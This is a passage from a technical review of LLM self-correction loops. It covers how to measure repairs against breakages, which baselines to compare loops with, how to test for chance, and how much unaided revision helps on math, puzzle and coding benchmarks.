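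A score that rises and then falls is stronger evidence that a rate has changed, because constant rates can only move the score in one direction as long as c + γ is below 1. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), where each revision replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-8B's average over six benchmarks peaked after the second round and dipped slightly after the third. The dip was small enough to be chance, but if it was real, at least one of the rates had changed.

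An item's history can also matter, because an answer the model has just repaired may be more likely to become wrong in the next round than one that was right all along, although both count as right when the round begins. Reitich tested this on a chain of two different steps by comparing the measured change from start to finish with the change predicted by combining the two steps' rates. When the measured and predicted changes came from the same problems, they differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on average, and the largest difference in any group of problems was 0.13. For that chain, whether an answer was right at the halfway point was a decent but incomplete summary of its history.

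The safest approach is to log repairs and breakages for every round and use the formula as a rough forecast. *FormalRx* (2026) reports such a log for a loop that translates mathematical problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Over three rounds, the loop gained 4, 6 and 3 correct translations and lost 2 each time. The numbers are tiny, but the steady losses can be traced to a checker that kept sending correct translations back for revision.

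### Correct now, or correct at some round

If a loop produces four versions, an item can be scored as correct either when the latest version is right or when any version so far has been right. The second score can never fall, no matter how many defects the later rounds add.

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the errors that revision removed with the ones it added. Its system checks a mathematical answer backward, against the conditions of the problem, and forward, through the reasoning. It has algebra software to help, so this is guided revision. The test used 170 competition problems and seven model set-ups, which made 1,190 attempts, of which 543 were initially right. Of the 647 wrong answers, 288 became right at least once, but 27 of those were wrong again by the end, which left 261 repaired. Of the 543 answers that were right at the start, 22 ended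 up wrong.

The stricter count includes only the 782 answers (65.7%) that were right at the end. Counting every answer that was right at some round gives 831 (69.8%). The four-point difference comes entirely from answers that the system got right and later made wrong. Comparing only the first and last versions also misses changes in another 16 answers, which started right, went wrong and recovered.

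"Correct at some round" is a fair score if something outside the model can pick out the right version. A loop that stops as soon as a reliable test passes never revises a correct answer, so its γ is zero. The formula of Yang and colleagues then becomes

Acc_t = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − Acc_0),

which climbs towards 100%. With c = 0.40, the drafts that met 150 requirements would reach about 189 after three rounds, well above the 160 that the same reviser approaches on its own. An unaided loop has no such test, and scoring it on its best round gives it credit for knowing which version to keep.

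### Counting requirements instead of whole answers

The arithmetic so far is the same whether an item is an answer or a requirement. But several requirements usually apply to the same output, which changes what the counts mean.

Suppose the 200 requirements are divided among 20 notes, ten to a note. Ten notes are perfect, and the other ten have five defects each. The revision repairs two defects in each defective note, 20 in all. It also adds 15 new defects, one in each perfect note and five among the defective notes. The number of met requirements rises from 150 to 155, as before, but the number of notes that meet every requirement falls from ten to zero. If all 15 new defects had been in the defective notes, there would still be ten perfect notes. The four-cell table for requirements is identical in both cases, so a second table that counts whole notes is also needed.

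One bad output can also dominate the count. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a coding agent a map of which tests depended on which files, so it could run the relevant tests before submitting a change. Over 100 tasks, the share of previously passing tests that the agent broke fell from 6.08% (562 tests) to 1.82% (155 tests). But the share of its changes that broke at least one test rose slightly, from 30.2% to 33.3%.

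Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 tests saved. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. In the other, it broke all 80 without the map, and with the map it submitted no change. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count tests because breaking 322 is far worse than breaking one, which is reasonable. But tests that fail together because of one bad change are not independent evidence, so any estimate of uncertainty has to treat them as a group.

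Requirements for the same output can also conflict. The tenants' note has to include a phone number and stay under 120 words. A reviser that adds the number may go over the limit, and one that then cuts the note may drop the number again. *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime* (Eshghie, 2025) describes loops that break one constraint each time they satisfy another. In the pooled table, this produces ordinary-looking values of c and γ. A table with a row for each requirement shows the same two requirements alternating between met and broken every round, which means that changing the loop's instructions would help more than running another round.

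Some faults that seem new after a revision were already in the original. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o repaired configuration files for computer systems, and each file had to pass a validity check and a planning check before it reached a policy check. Repair cut validity failures from 27 to 8 and planning failures from 19 to 7, but policy failures rose from 9 to 14. The paper attributes the increase to files that had previously failed before reaching the policy check. The auditor should therefore run every check on both versions where possible, and otherwise record the requirement as "not reached" rather than as met.

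When work continues over many requests, each request adds requirements and the old ones still apply. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* followed coding agents through long chains of requests on the same software. It found 1,251 cases where a change broke a passing test. In 1,111 of them, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agents were mostly breaking features they had built themselves. An audit limited to the newest request's requirements would have missed all 1,111.

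## What should a self-critique loop be compared with?

The correction and corruption rates show what changed between a draft and its revision, but not whether the critique caused the change or whether the loop was worth running. Answering either question requires comparing the loop with a second procedure, and the choice of procedure can reverse the result. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, had a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters repair its failed programs using test output. The share of tasks solved was 12.2 percentage points higher with repair than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than when the model was given the original question again, up to the same number of times.

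A self-critique loop uses more computing than a single attempt and gives the model extra tries. Its later prompts are also longer and may contain information that the first one lacked. Any of these differences could raise the score even if the critique were worthless.

| Compare the loop with | To avoid wrongly concluding that |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts that cost as much as the loop | the critique helped, when any extra spending would have |
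| A majority vote, or the best of several drafts | revising is the best use of several drafts |
| A first prompt as detailed as the critique prompt | the model found a defect, when the second prompt revealed a requirement |
| A "critique" of equal length with no content | the advice helped, when a longer prompt or the news of failure did |
| A second attempt with no critique | the critique was needed, when trying again was enough |

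### When an answer key decides what to revise

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without an answer key, using GPT-4 on 200 randomly chosen GSM8K word problems. Without the key, the model got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of revision and 178 after two. With the key, the researchers checked each answer and let the model revise only the wrong ones, and the score rose to 195.

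Reitich worked out how many repairs these totals allow. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to repair, so the first unaided round repaired between 0 and 9. The total fell by eight, so the round must have broken eight more answers than it repaired, or between 8 and 17. The correction rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. In the run with the key, GPT-4 could not break a right answer, so it must have repaired exactly four of the nine.

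The key helped mainly by protecting the 191 answers that were already right, which the model did badly on its own. The key helped even more on multiple-choice questions. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one unaided round but rose to 89.7% with the key and at most two rounds. Each question has five options. Replacing every wrong answer with a random untried option, and doing so once more if that was also wrong, would fix half of the wrong answers on average and raise the score to about 88% without any critique.

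Stopping the loop when a test passes is legitimate if the user will have the same test when using the loop, as with a program that comes with a good test suite. Even then, every procedure in the comparison must be allowed to stop the same way.

### Giving the first draft a fair chance

One of Madaan and colleagues' tasks was to write sentences that use all of 20 to 30 given concepts. They didn't make clear in the first prompt that every concept had to appear, but in the critique prompt they asked the model which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, the loop raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls to the model. They then added to the first prompt an instruction to include every concept. A single call now covered 81.8%, and running the loop on those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

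Suppose the manager's first prompt asks for a "short" note to tenants, and only the critique prompt mentions the 120-word limit. The loop then gets credit for a fix that would have been unnecessary if the first prompt had stated the limit.

Kamoi and colleagues found this problem in many studies in their 2024 survey, which covers work up to May of that year. In studies of removing harmful content, the first prompt often didn't ask for a harmless answer. In Madaan and colleagues' work, some first-draft prompts included examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts had correct ones. Other systems searched the web to check a draft but not to write it. The survey's standard is the "best-possible" first draft, made with every resource the reviser can use. A program that runs code is a reasonable exception, because there is nothing to run until a draft exists.

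Kamoi and colleagues also distinguish three questions that earlier papers had mixed together. The first is whether a model can improve its best possible draft alone, and the second is whether it can do so with outside information. Comparing the draft with the revision is enough to answer either. The third is whether the loop's final output is better than what other methods would produce. Answering it requires a comparison with strong methods that use a similar amount of computation, but the first draft doesn't have to be strong. A company choosing a product mostly cares about the third question, while a claim that models can correct themselves depends on the first.

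In their checklist, they ask researchers to state which question each study addresses, keep the answer key out of the loop, and report how much data and computing any extra training used. They also recommend measuring the quality of the critiques directly. Researchers who report failure should also check that the critique prompt isn't the cause, because a careless one could make any loop look useless. Huang and colleagues partly did this by trying three wordings with GPT-4-Turbo on 200 problems. After one round, accuracy had dropped from 91.5% to 88.0%, 90.0% or 91.0%, so the least harmful wording reduced the number of correct answers by one.

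### Buying fresh attempts with the same budget

The standard comparison on questions with short answers is a **majority vote**, also called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times independently, and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this method with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. After two rounds, the debate had used nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A vote over three responses, the comparison used in the original debate paper, scored 82.5%, but a vote over nine responses, the same number as the debate, scored 88.2%.

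Matching the number of responses is still rough, because a critique may be longer or shorter than an answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token (the word fragments that models read and write) that each method generated. For each question, Mirzaei also generated 16 independent answers, then repeatedly drew groups of various sizes from them and took each group's majority vote. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens generated, so each method could be compared with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. The test covered up to seven methods, three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and two mathematics benchmarks with 150 questions each.

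None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably beating the vote, and ten showed one doing reliably worse. On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with Madaan and colleagues' loop and 73.0% with a vote that used the same amount of compute. Mirzaei's results also suggest why the loop did worse. In five of the six settings, it was exactly as accurate as a single answer, although it generated about five or six times as many tokens. Using the extra tokens for a vote instead raised accuracy by several points.

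Mirzaei also found that a loop can look economical because it never revises anything. When the smallest model was asked whether its own answer was correct, it output "yes" for every question, so Shinn and colleagues' method never retried. The method scored about as well as a single answer at nearly the same cost. Any comparison should therefore report how often the loop revised an answer.

A vote is impossible when no two outputs are the same, as with the tenants' note. The loop should then be compared with **best-of-n**, in which the model writes n drafts and a judge picks one. The result depends heavily on the judge. Mirzaei had models choose among their own eight answers, then took a majority vote over the same answers. On competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's choices were right 52.0% of the time and the vote was right 69.3% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter model,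 the gap was only 1.3 points, which could be chance. For the note, it seems fairest to use the same judge in both procedures, to pick the best of several independent notes in one and to decide when the loop has finished in the other.

The result can also depend on which resources are counted. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. Including input tokens put best-of-n further behind the vote. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation? (2026)* cites work in which counting memory access removed much of the apparent advantage of sampling from small models.

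Some evidence favors revision when it uses the same amount of compute or less. *CoRefine* (2026) uses signals of the model's confidence to decide how many more rounds to run, and it matched or exceeded majority voting with far fewer tokens. But the vote in that comparison used its full number of samples on every question, even easy ones. A vote that stopped once one answer had a safe lead would have been a stronger baseline. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviewed several revision methods and found none shown to give better answers than parallel sampling when the model had no special training.

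### Separating the advice from the second try

A self-critique loop may beat fresh attempts for reasons unrelated to what the critique said. Verma tested this with four kinds of retry on 378 short Python tasks. The first only repeated the original prompt. The second added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, which served as a placebo. The third also added the real test output, and the fourth also asked the model to diagnose the failure before rewriting. All four started from the same first drafts and allowed up to eight retries.

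| Share of tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and empty notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Giving models the test output was never detectably better than giving them the empty notice. The two smaller models did worse when they could see the failed program, apparently because they copied it. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. The drop in performance was smaller for models with better first drafts, and at 7 billion parameters the differences could be due to chance.

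In all four conditions, retries stopped once a program passed the tests used for scoring. This gave every condition the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but the experiment couldn't detect a model breaking its own correct programs.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) ran a similar placebo experiment on three small coding models and got a different result for test output. Generic diagnostic remarks attached to the same failed code did not work as well as real test results. Both studies found that showing a small model only the failed code works poorly, but it is still unsettled whether test output helps models of this size.

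A placebo critique should also be as long as the real one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small-model agents, found that the content of an error message seemed to have a small effect, but part of that effect came from the message's length and position in the prompt.

The simplest control omits the critique and tells the model only that another attempt is needed. Stechly et al. (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this on reasoning and planning tasks with a verifier that reliably recognised correct answers. Asking again after each rejection kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback. In such a system, most of the improvement comes from the verifier and the extra attempts.

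### Does repair beat resampling for stronger models?

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared up to five rounds of code repair with five fresh samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Fresh samples solved more problems with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair solved more with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two methods tied with Qwen3 32B. These results fit Verma's finding that building on a better first draft does less harm.

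Feedback wasn't the only difference in this comparison, because repair always used the model's most likely wording while the fresh samples were randomised. The leads amount to four and six problems, with no confidence intervals. With the 70B model, repair used about half as many tokens as fresh sampling, but it stopped at its first success, while fresh sampling drew five programs for every problem. In Verma's experiment, where both could stop early, fresh attempts used fewer tokens.

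Starting again takes more tokens as the work gets longer. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gave coding agents a total budget of 75,000 tokens and tested policies that abandoned unpromising attempts after 20,000. In one setting, agents that continued solved 28.7% of tasks, while agents under a typical restart policy solved 20.7%. Between 91% and 100% of runs needed more tokens than a restarted agent had left.

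A restart can do about as well as resuming a failed attempt if it gets more budget. In *PAUSE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new repair plans for 223 failed coding tasks. Agents that resumed the failed attempt with their remaining budget recovered 79 tasks, and agents that started over with a full budget recovered 81. Restarting discards little when the task is a ten-line function, but an agent that has used 20,000 tokens to read a codebase would lose useful work. Both results come from guided revision, so they provide little evidence about whether a model's own critique would help.

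### Starting every condition from the same draft

Comparing two kinds of critique over several rounds can also mislead, because the critique that fixes more hard programs in one round has more easily broken programs in the next. Suppose you have 100 programs, 60 easy and 40 hard, and all of them start out wrong. In the first round, critique A fixes the 60 easy programs and 20 hard ones, while critique B fixes only the 60 easy ones. In the second round, both critiques break 5% of correct easy programs and 30% of correct hard ones. A breaks 9 of its 80 correct programs (11%), and B breaks 3 of its 60 (5%). The two critiques are equally likely to break any given correct program, but A looks twice as destructive because 20 of its correct programs are hard and none of B's are.

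The total score after two rounds is still a fair comparison because both critiques began with the same 100 programs. But each critique's second-round corruption rate is calculated only on the programs that survived its first round, and those groups differ, so the two rates can't be compared fairly.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, avoid this by starting every condition from the same saved programs. For each coding task, they saved one wrong program and one correct program before assigning any feedback. The model then revised each program once under every condition, with matching random seeds. They used a fixed rule to select the correct program from earlier runs, so nobody could choose a convenient example. The model could return a program unchanged, and unusable replies stayed in the count. In one condition, the model received neutral text with exactly as many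 characters as the real feedback report, although the number of tokens differed somewhat.

Only 27 of the 30 tasks had both a wrong and a correct program, so the results of this method apply only to tasks that the model could sometimes solve. A single revision from a frozen draft also can't show how a whole loop ends. To measure both, a study has to run the free loop as well, as Gao and colleagues did.

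### How much could be chance?

When the same items are scored before and after revision, **McNemar's test** uses only those that changed. If revision has no overall effect, each change is as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like a coin toss. With r repairs and b breakages, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where n = r + b, m is the smaller of r and b, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If r and b are equal, p is 1.)

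GPT-4's total fell from 191 to 183, but how strongly this suggests harm depends on the individual changes, which the totals don't show. If the fall came from eight breakages and no repairs, p is 0.008, which is strong evidence of harm. If it came from 17 breakages and nine repairs, p is 0.17, and the fall could easily be chance.

A loop may have an effect even if the result isn't statistically significant. Mirzaei calculates that a test with 150 paired questions can usually detect only differences of at least five or six points.

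A model can also give different answers when a test is repeated, so a study needs several random seeds. Mirzaei ran each randomised method only once and warns that the reported intervals are therefore too narrow. Turning off random sampling may not remove this variation. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Llama 3.3 70B's first-draft score varied from 81.1% to 84.1% between runs that should have been identical, apparently because of the service hosting the model.

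Extra seeds don't add tasks, however. In one comparison by Gao and colleagues, 27 tasks with five seeds each gave 135 pairs of runs. One condition broke 13 correct programs and the other broke none. Treating those 13 cases as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0002, but all 13 came from three tasks. With the task as the unit of analysis, the p-value was 0.25. The usual remedy is to average the results across seeds within each task and then compare the tasks.

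Testing many methods also produces false positives. If 36 independent comparisons had no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 84%. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. In Mirzaei's study, 15 comparisons were significant before correction. Ten remained significant after a correction within each combination of model and benchmark, but only two did after a correction across all 36 comparisons.

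A perfect record needs the same caution. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in 30 independent tasks is (1 − q)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A loop with no failures in 30 tasks could still fail on up to about 9.5% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues calculated this limit for a check that accepted no faulty program in their test. If they had counted its 1,877 accepted revisions as independent, the limit would have been 0.16%. Counting by task, they would have needed 299 tasks without a failure to bring the limit below 1%.

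## Does unaided revision help on tasks with checkable answers?

Researchers can score a draft and its revision objectively when a question has a known answer or a program has a hidden test suite. Results on these tasks conflict. In one 2026 experiment, a model nearly doubled its score by rereading its own answers. In another, a model broke about a third of its correct programs when revising them.

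### Puzzles that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues obtained some of the best results for unaided revision. They had five models answer six benchmarks and revise each answer once. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model (version 3 on some benchmarks and 2.5 on the rest, because version 3 became unavailable midway).

Revision helped most clearly on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. Each of the 234 puzzles lists conditions such as "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x7 is true", and the model has to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. A solution can take a long search to find, but the model can check one by reading down the list, which the second prompt told it to do. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. Averaged over the five models,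 revision removed about 66% of the errors. At worst, it changed 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

Two harder tests lacked such a simple check. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) has 23 kinds of reasoning problem, some multiple-choice and some with open answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge, and Stav and colleagues used 200 of its multiple-choice questions. On both tests, the model wrote a critique and then a new answer. Up to 13.25% of all answers went from right to wrong.

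Those are shares of all answers, which hides some of the damage when few were right at the start. Correction and corruption rates show it better:

| Correction rate / corruption rate | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 0.5% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
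| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 0.7% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0.5% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 of the 200 questions right at first. When it revised its answers, it lost 17 of those and gained 22 others, so its score rose by 2.5 points, but it got only five questions right both times. Two unrelated attempts with the same scores would have about three right answers in common by chance, so Haiku's revision was hardly different from guessing again.

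The paper marks two of the HLE gains as statistically significant. DeepSeek V3.1 repaired 30 answers and broke 17, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite repaired 31 and broke 17. A two-sided McNemar's test gives p-values of about 0.08 and 0.06, so the paper presumably used a one-sided test. The SAT gains are so large that they are significant under either test.

To test whether checkability explains the pattern, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each BBEH sub-task on how easily an answer could be verified and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Models gained 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lost 4.3 on movie recommendations, where there is little to verify.

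The relationship is loose, though. The logic puzzles scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, and bracket matching, the sub-task rated most verifiable, gained just 3.1 points. For individual models, the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.68 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.13 (Gemini 3 Pro).

The remaining benchmarks were word games, where revision meant reconsidering a move. Most scores rose a little. The most notable exception was in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner towards certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Small differences in these games mean little, because Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though the model never changed a guess.

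### What the gains were measured against

The first drafts on BBEH may have been weaker than necessary. For open questions, the first prompt called the model "a precise short-answer engine" and didn't ask for reasoning, while the revision prompt asked for reasoning and then the answer. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no facts or constraints, which addresses the problem Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier work. But asking for reasoning can raise a score by itself. Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that a simple step-by-step prompt was competitive with self-correction methods in accuracy and efficiency.

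Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with other methods using the same amount of compute. They ran all models with random sampling turned off and didn't try a majority vote, which at least matched revision in Mirzaei's tests of small models. On SAT, a few lines of code can check an answer perfectly, so a user could draw fresh answers until one passes. The SAT result is good evidence that models can check their own work when the check is simple and they are told to carry it out, but weak evidence that revising is the best way to solve SAT puzzles.

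Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, report that self-correction mostly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose for o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, did not change overall for o4-mini, and fell for the other models, including GPT-5.

### Newer models on competition mathematics

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, tested more recent models on 170 competition problems. They mainly studied a new checking method that uses mathematical software, but for comparison they also ran Madaan and colleagues' original loop for up to three rounds. The original loop raised the scores of all four models.

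| | First answers right | Right after the loop | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.8% | 51.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 53.5% | 57.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.5% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Across the four models, the loop corrected 68 of 393 wrong answers and made 13 of 287 right answers wrong. Three other unaided methods, including one in which the model first wrote a checklist, gained about four points on average, half the original loop's gain.

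All four models can reason at length before they answer, but Zou and colleagues had turned that off. These gains may simply come from the loop restoring some of the thinking the models would normally have done. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the loop used about 36,000 tokens per problem, compared with 6,500 for the first answer.

In the study, the loop beat a majority vote over three answers on every model. But the vote was a weak comparison. It also had random sampling turned off, so its three answers would tend to be alike, and on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it used less than a third of the loop's tokens. Whether revision beats a stronger vote on these problems is still an open question.

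### Critics that find bugs in working programs

Results for code are worse. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) gave seven models one chance to revise their programs on three Python benchmarks. Unaided revision lowered the share of correct programs in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 8.1 percentage points, and raised it in four. When the revision step also ran the code, starting from the same first drafts, the share did not fall in any combination.

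*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* attributes the damage to the critic. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, critics reported nonexistent flaws in working programs, and the reviser introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Using a smaller model as the critic to save money made the problem worse, and it raised the total cost because the loop ran for more rounds.

Code can be checked by running it. A model that only reads a program has to predict what the program would do, which is much harder than checking a list of SAT conditions. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) had two models, Qwen3-32B and CWM, predict the output of their own code and revise accordingly. Without special training for this, their scores fell. The models often predicted the output wrongly, and they also ignored the feedback.

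Unaided revision can increase the number of problems a model solves even when the model often criticises correct programs. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, counted these false alarms for several revision methods. They tested GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems using TextGrad, a method in which the model judges its own work. It criticised a correct program on 113 problems on average, which is at least 62% of the problems for which it had produced a correct program at some stage. Yet after 20 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 62.7% to 69.9%. The three other models in the study also improved.

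A second method, ConTested, has the model write tests and then repair the code and the tests together. It raised false alarms on about 105 problems, slightly fewer than TextGrad, but GPT-5.2's score fell to 55.6%. The number of false alarms is therefore a poor predictor of how much the score falls. One possible reason is that a reviser can respond to a vague complaint with a harmless edit, but can satisfy a wrong test only by making the code produce a specific wrong output.

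Dong and colleagues' own method, ExeCRE, tries to keep wrong tests out of the loop. It has the model write ten slow but simple solutions to the problem and runs them all on hundreds of random inputs. A statistical model then estimates each solution's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their outputs. If the best solution's estimated reliability is at least 0.95, it supplies the expected outputs for new tests. Otherwise, the loop uses only the tests that came with the problem. With GPT-5.2, false alarms fell to 14 problems and the score reached 72.8%. This guided revision beat TextGrad by only 2.9 points despite far fewer false alarms, which suggests that most of TextGrad's false alarms wasted effort without breaking anything.

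TextGrad's gains are hard to reconcile with the results in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, since both come from LiveCodeBench. The loops differed in their prompts, models and number of rounds, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li proposes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because those errors come more from misunderstanding the problem than from arithmetic slips.

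The evidence comes from 500 of the harder GSM8K word problems. DeepSeek, which got 94% of them right, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). DeepSeek made so few errors that this difference could easily be due to chance. A model that corrects 28% of its errors on average would correct five or fewer out of 30 about one time in eight. When the models had up to three rounds, DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, a much wider gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

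Li's explanation for the gap is less well supported, because each model classified its own errors as slips or misunderstandings. A model that has misread a problem may well classify its error as a slip. Li also gave the models only their wrong answers to revise, so the experiment can't show how often revision turns correct answers into wrong ones, or whether it would have helped any of the models overall.

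A simpler explanation is that strong models gain little because they have little room to improve. A model that is right 94% of the time can't gain more than six points. Yang and colleagues' formula likewise predicts small gains for any model that starts near its limit, however shallow its errors are. Limited room for improvement explains why Gemini Pro gained only three points on SAT, where it corrected all its errors. But it can't explain a low correction rate, which measures the share of a model's initial errors that it fixes, so Li's claim has to be tested on correction rates.

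Outside GSM8K, a model's initial accuracy poorly predicts the share of its errors that it corrects. In Stav and colleagues' results, Gemini Pro was the strongest model on every benchmark, but its correction rate was the highest on SAT, second highest on multiple-choice BBEH, middling on HLE and lowest on open BBEH questions. In Zou and colleagues' results, Qwen3.6 35B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started with almost the same score, but DeepSeek corrected three times as large a share of its errors.

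Dong and colleagues' results for TextGrad show the opposite pattern from Li's. After subtracting the new faults it introduced, revision removed 19% of GPT-5.2's errors, 15% of DeepSeek V3.2's, 6% of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's and 4% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Among these four models, the stronger the model, the larger the share of errors removed.

Whether revision helps may depend on how far a problem exceeds the model's ability. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they revised failing programs up to ten times. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program ten times. That share was about 49% when the model could see its full history.

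This would account for both sets of results. GSM8K problems are within GPT-3.5's ability, so it could avoid many of its errors there on another try, while DeepSeek's 30 errors were mostly on problems that were hard for it. On contest programming, it is the stronger model, GPT-5.2, that can solve many of the problems it gets wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B can't. An error's depth would then depend on how hard the task is for the model. If so, a fresh attempt would also have avoided many of the errors that a model can repair.

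Li is probably right that some kinds of error resist revision more than others. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models quickly fixed syntax errors and crashes but struggled with faulty logic, even with feedback from running the code. But in the same experiments, the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving after the other models had levelled off.

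### Starting scores and prompts

Differences in starting scores explain some of the conflict between studies. Zou and colleagues' loop corrected 17.3% of wrong answers and corrupted 4.5% of right ones, raising the average score from 42% to 50%. By Reitich's break-even condition, those rates help only when fewer than about 79% of the initial answers are right. If the starting score were 95%, as GPT-4's was on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the same rates would lower it by 3.4 points.

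The same pattern appears within a single experiment. TextGrad lowered GPT-5.2's score on the easy LiveCodeBench problems from 99.6% to 98.2%, but raised it on the hard ones from 34.9% to 47.1%.

However, a low starting score does not guarantee a gain. Mistral Large's accuracy on multiple-choice BBEH fell from 27.75% to 26.5% after revision. Across the BBEH sub-tasks, Stav and colleagues found almost no correlation between the starting score and the gain (ρ = 0.05). The starting score matters most when it is already high, while at lower scores the kind of task seems to matter more.

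The wording of the revision prompt can cause a model to break correct answers. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a model solved 156 of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval on its first attempt. The second prompt included an instruction to always present a final function in a code block, which led the model to rewrite programs that worked. It fixed four of its eight failures but broke 51 of its 156 correct programs, so its score fell from 95.1% to 66.5%.

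The loop was supposed to revise only answers in which the model sounded unsure. It identified them by searching for certain phrases, but those phrases are also common in code comments, so it sent all 164 programs back for revision. The repaired version instead checks whether the code block is complete. It also asks the model to reply "CORRECT" if it finds no bug, and returns the first program unchanged if it does. According to the paper, this solved the problem.

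The repair changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed. Returning the original text is itself a safeguard, because the model can't introduce a new bug by recopying a program it has approved. This doesn't help when the critic reports a flaw that isn't there.

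## Do models fail at finding defects or at fixing them?

A wrong answer can survive revision because the model never noticed the error, or because it noticed it but couldn't fix it. A low correction rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so researchers test each step separately. They can point out a defect and measure how often the model fixes it, or plant a known defect in sound work and measure how often the model finds it.

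### Pointing out the mistake

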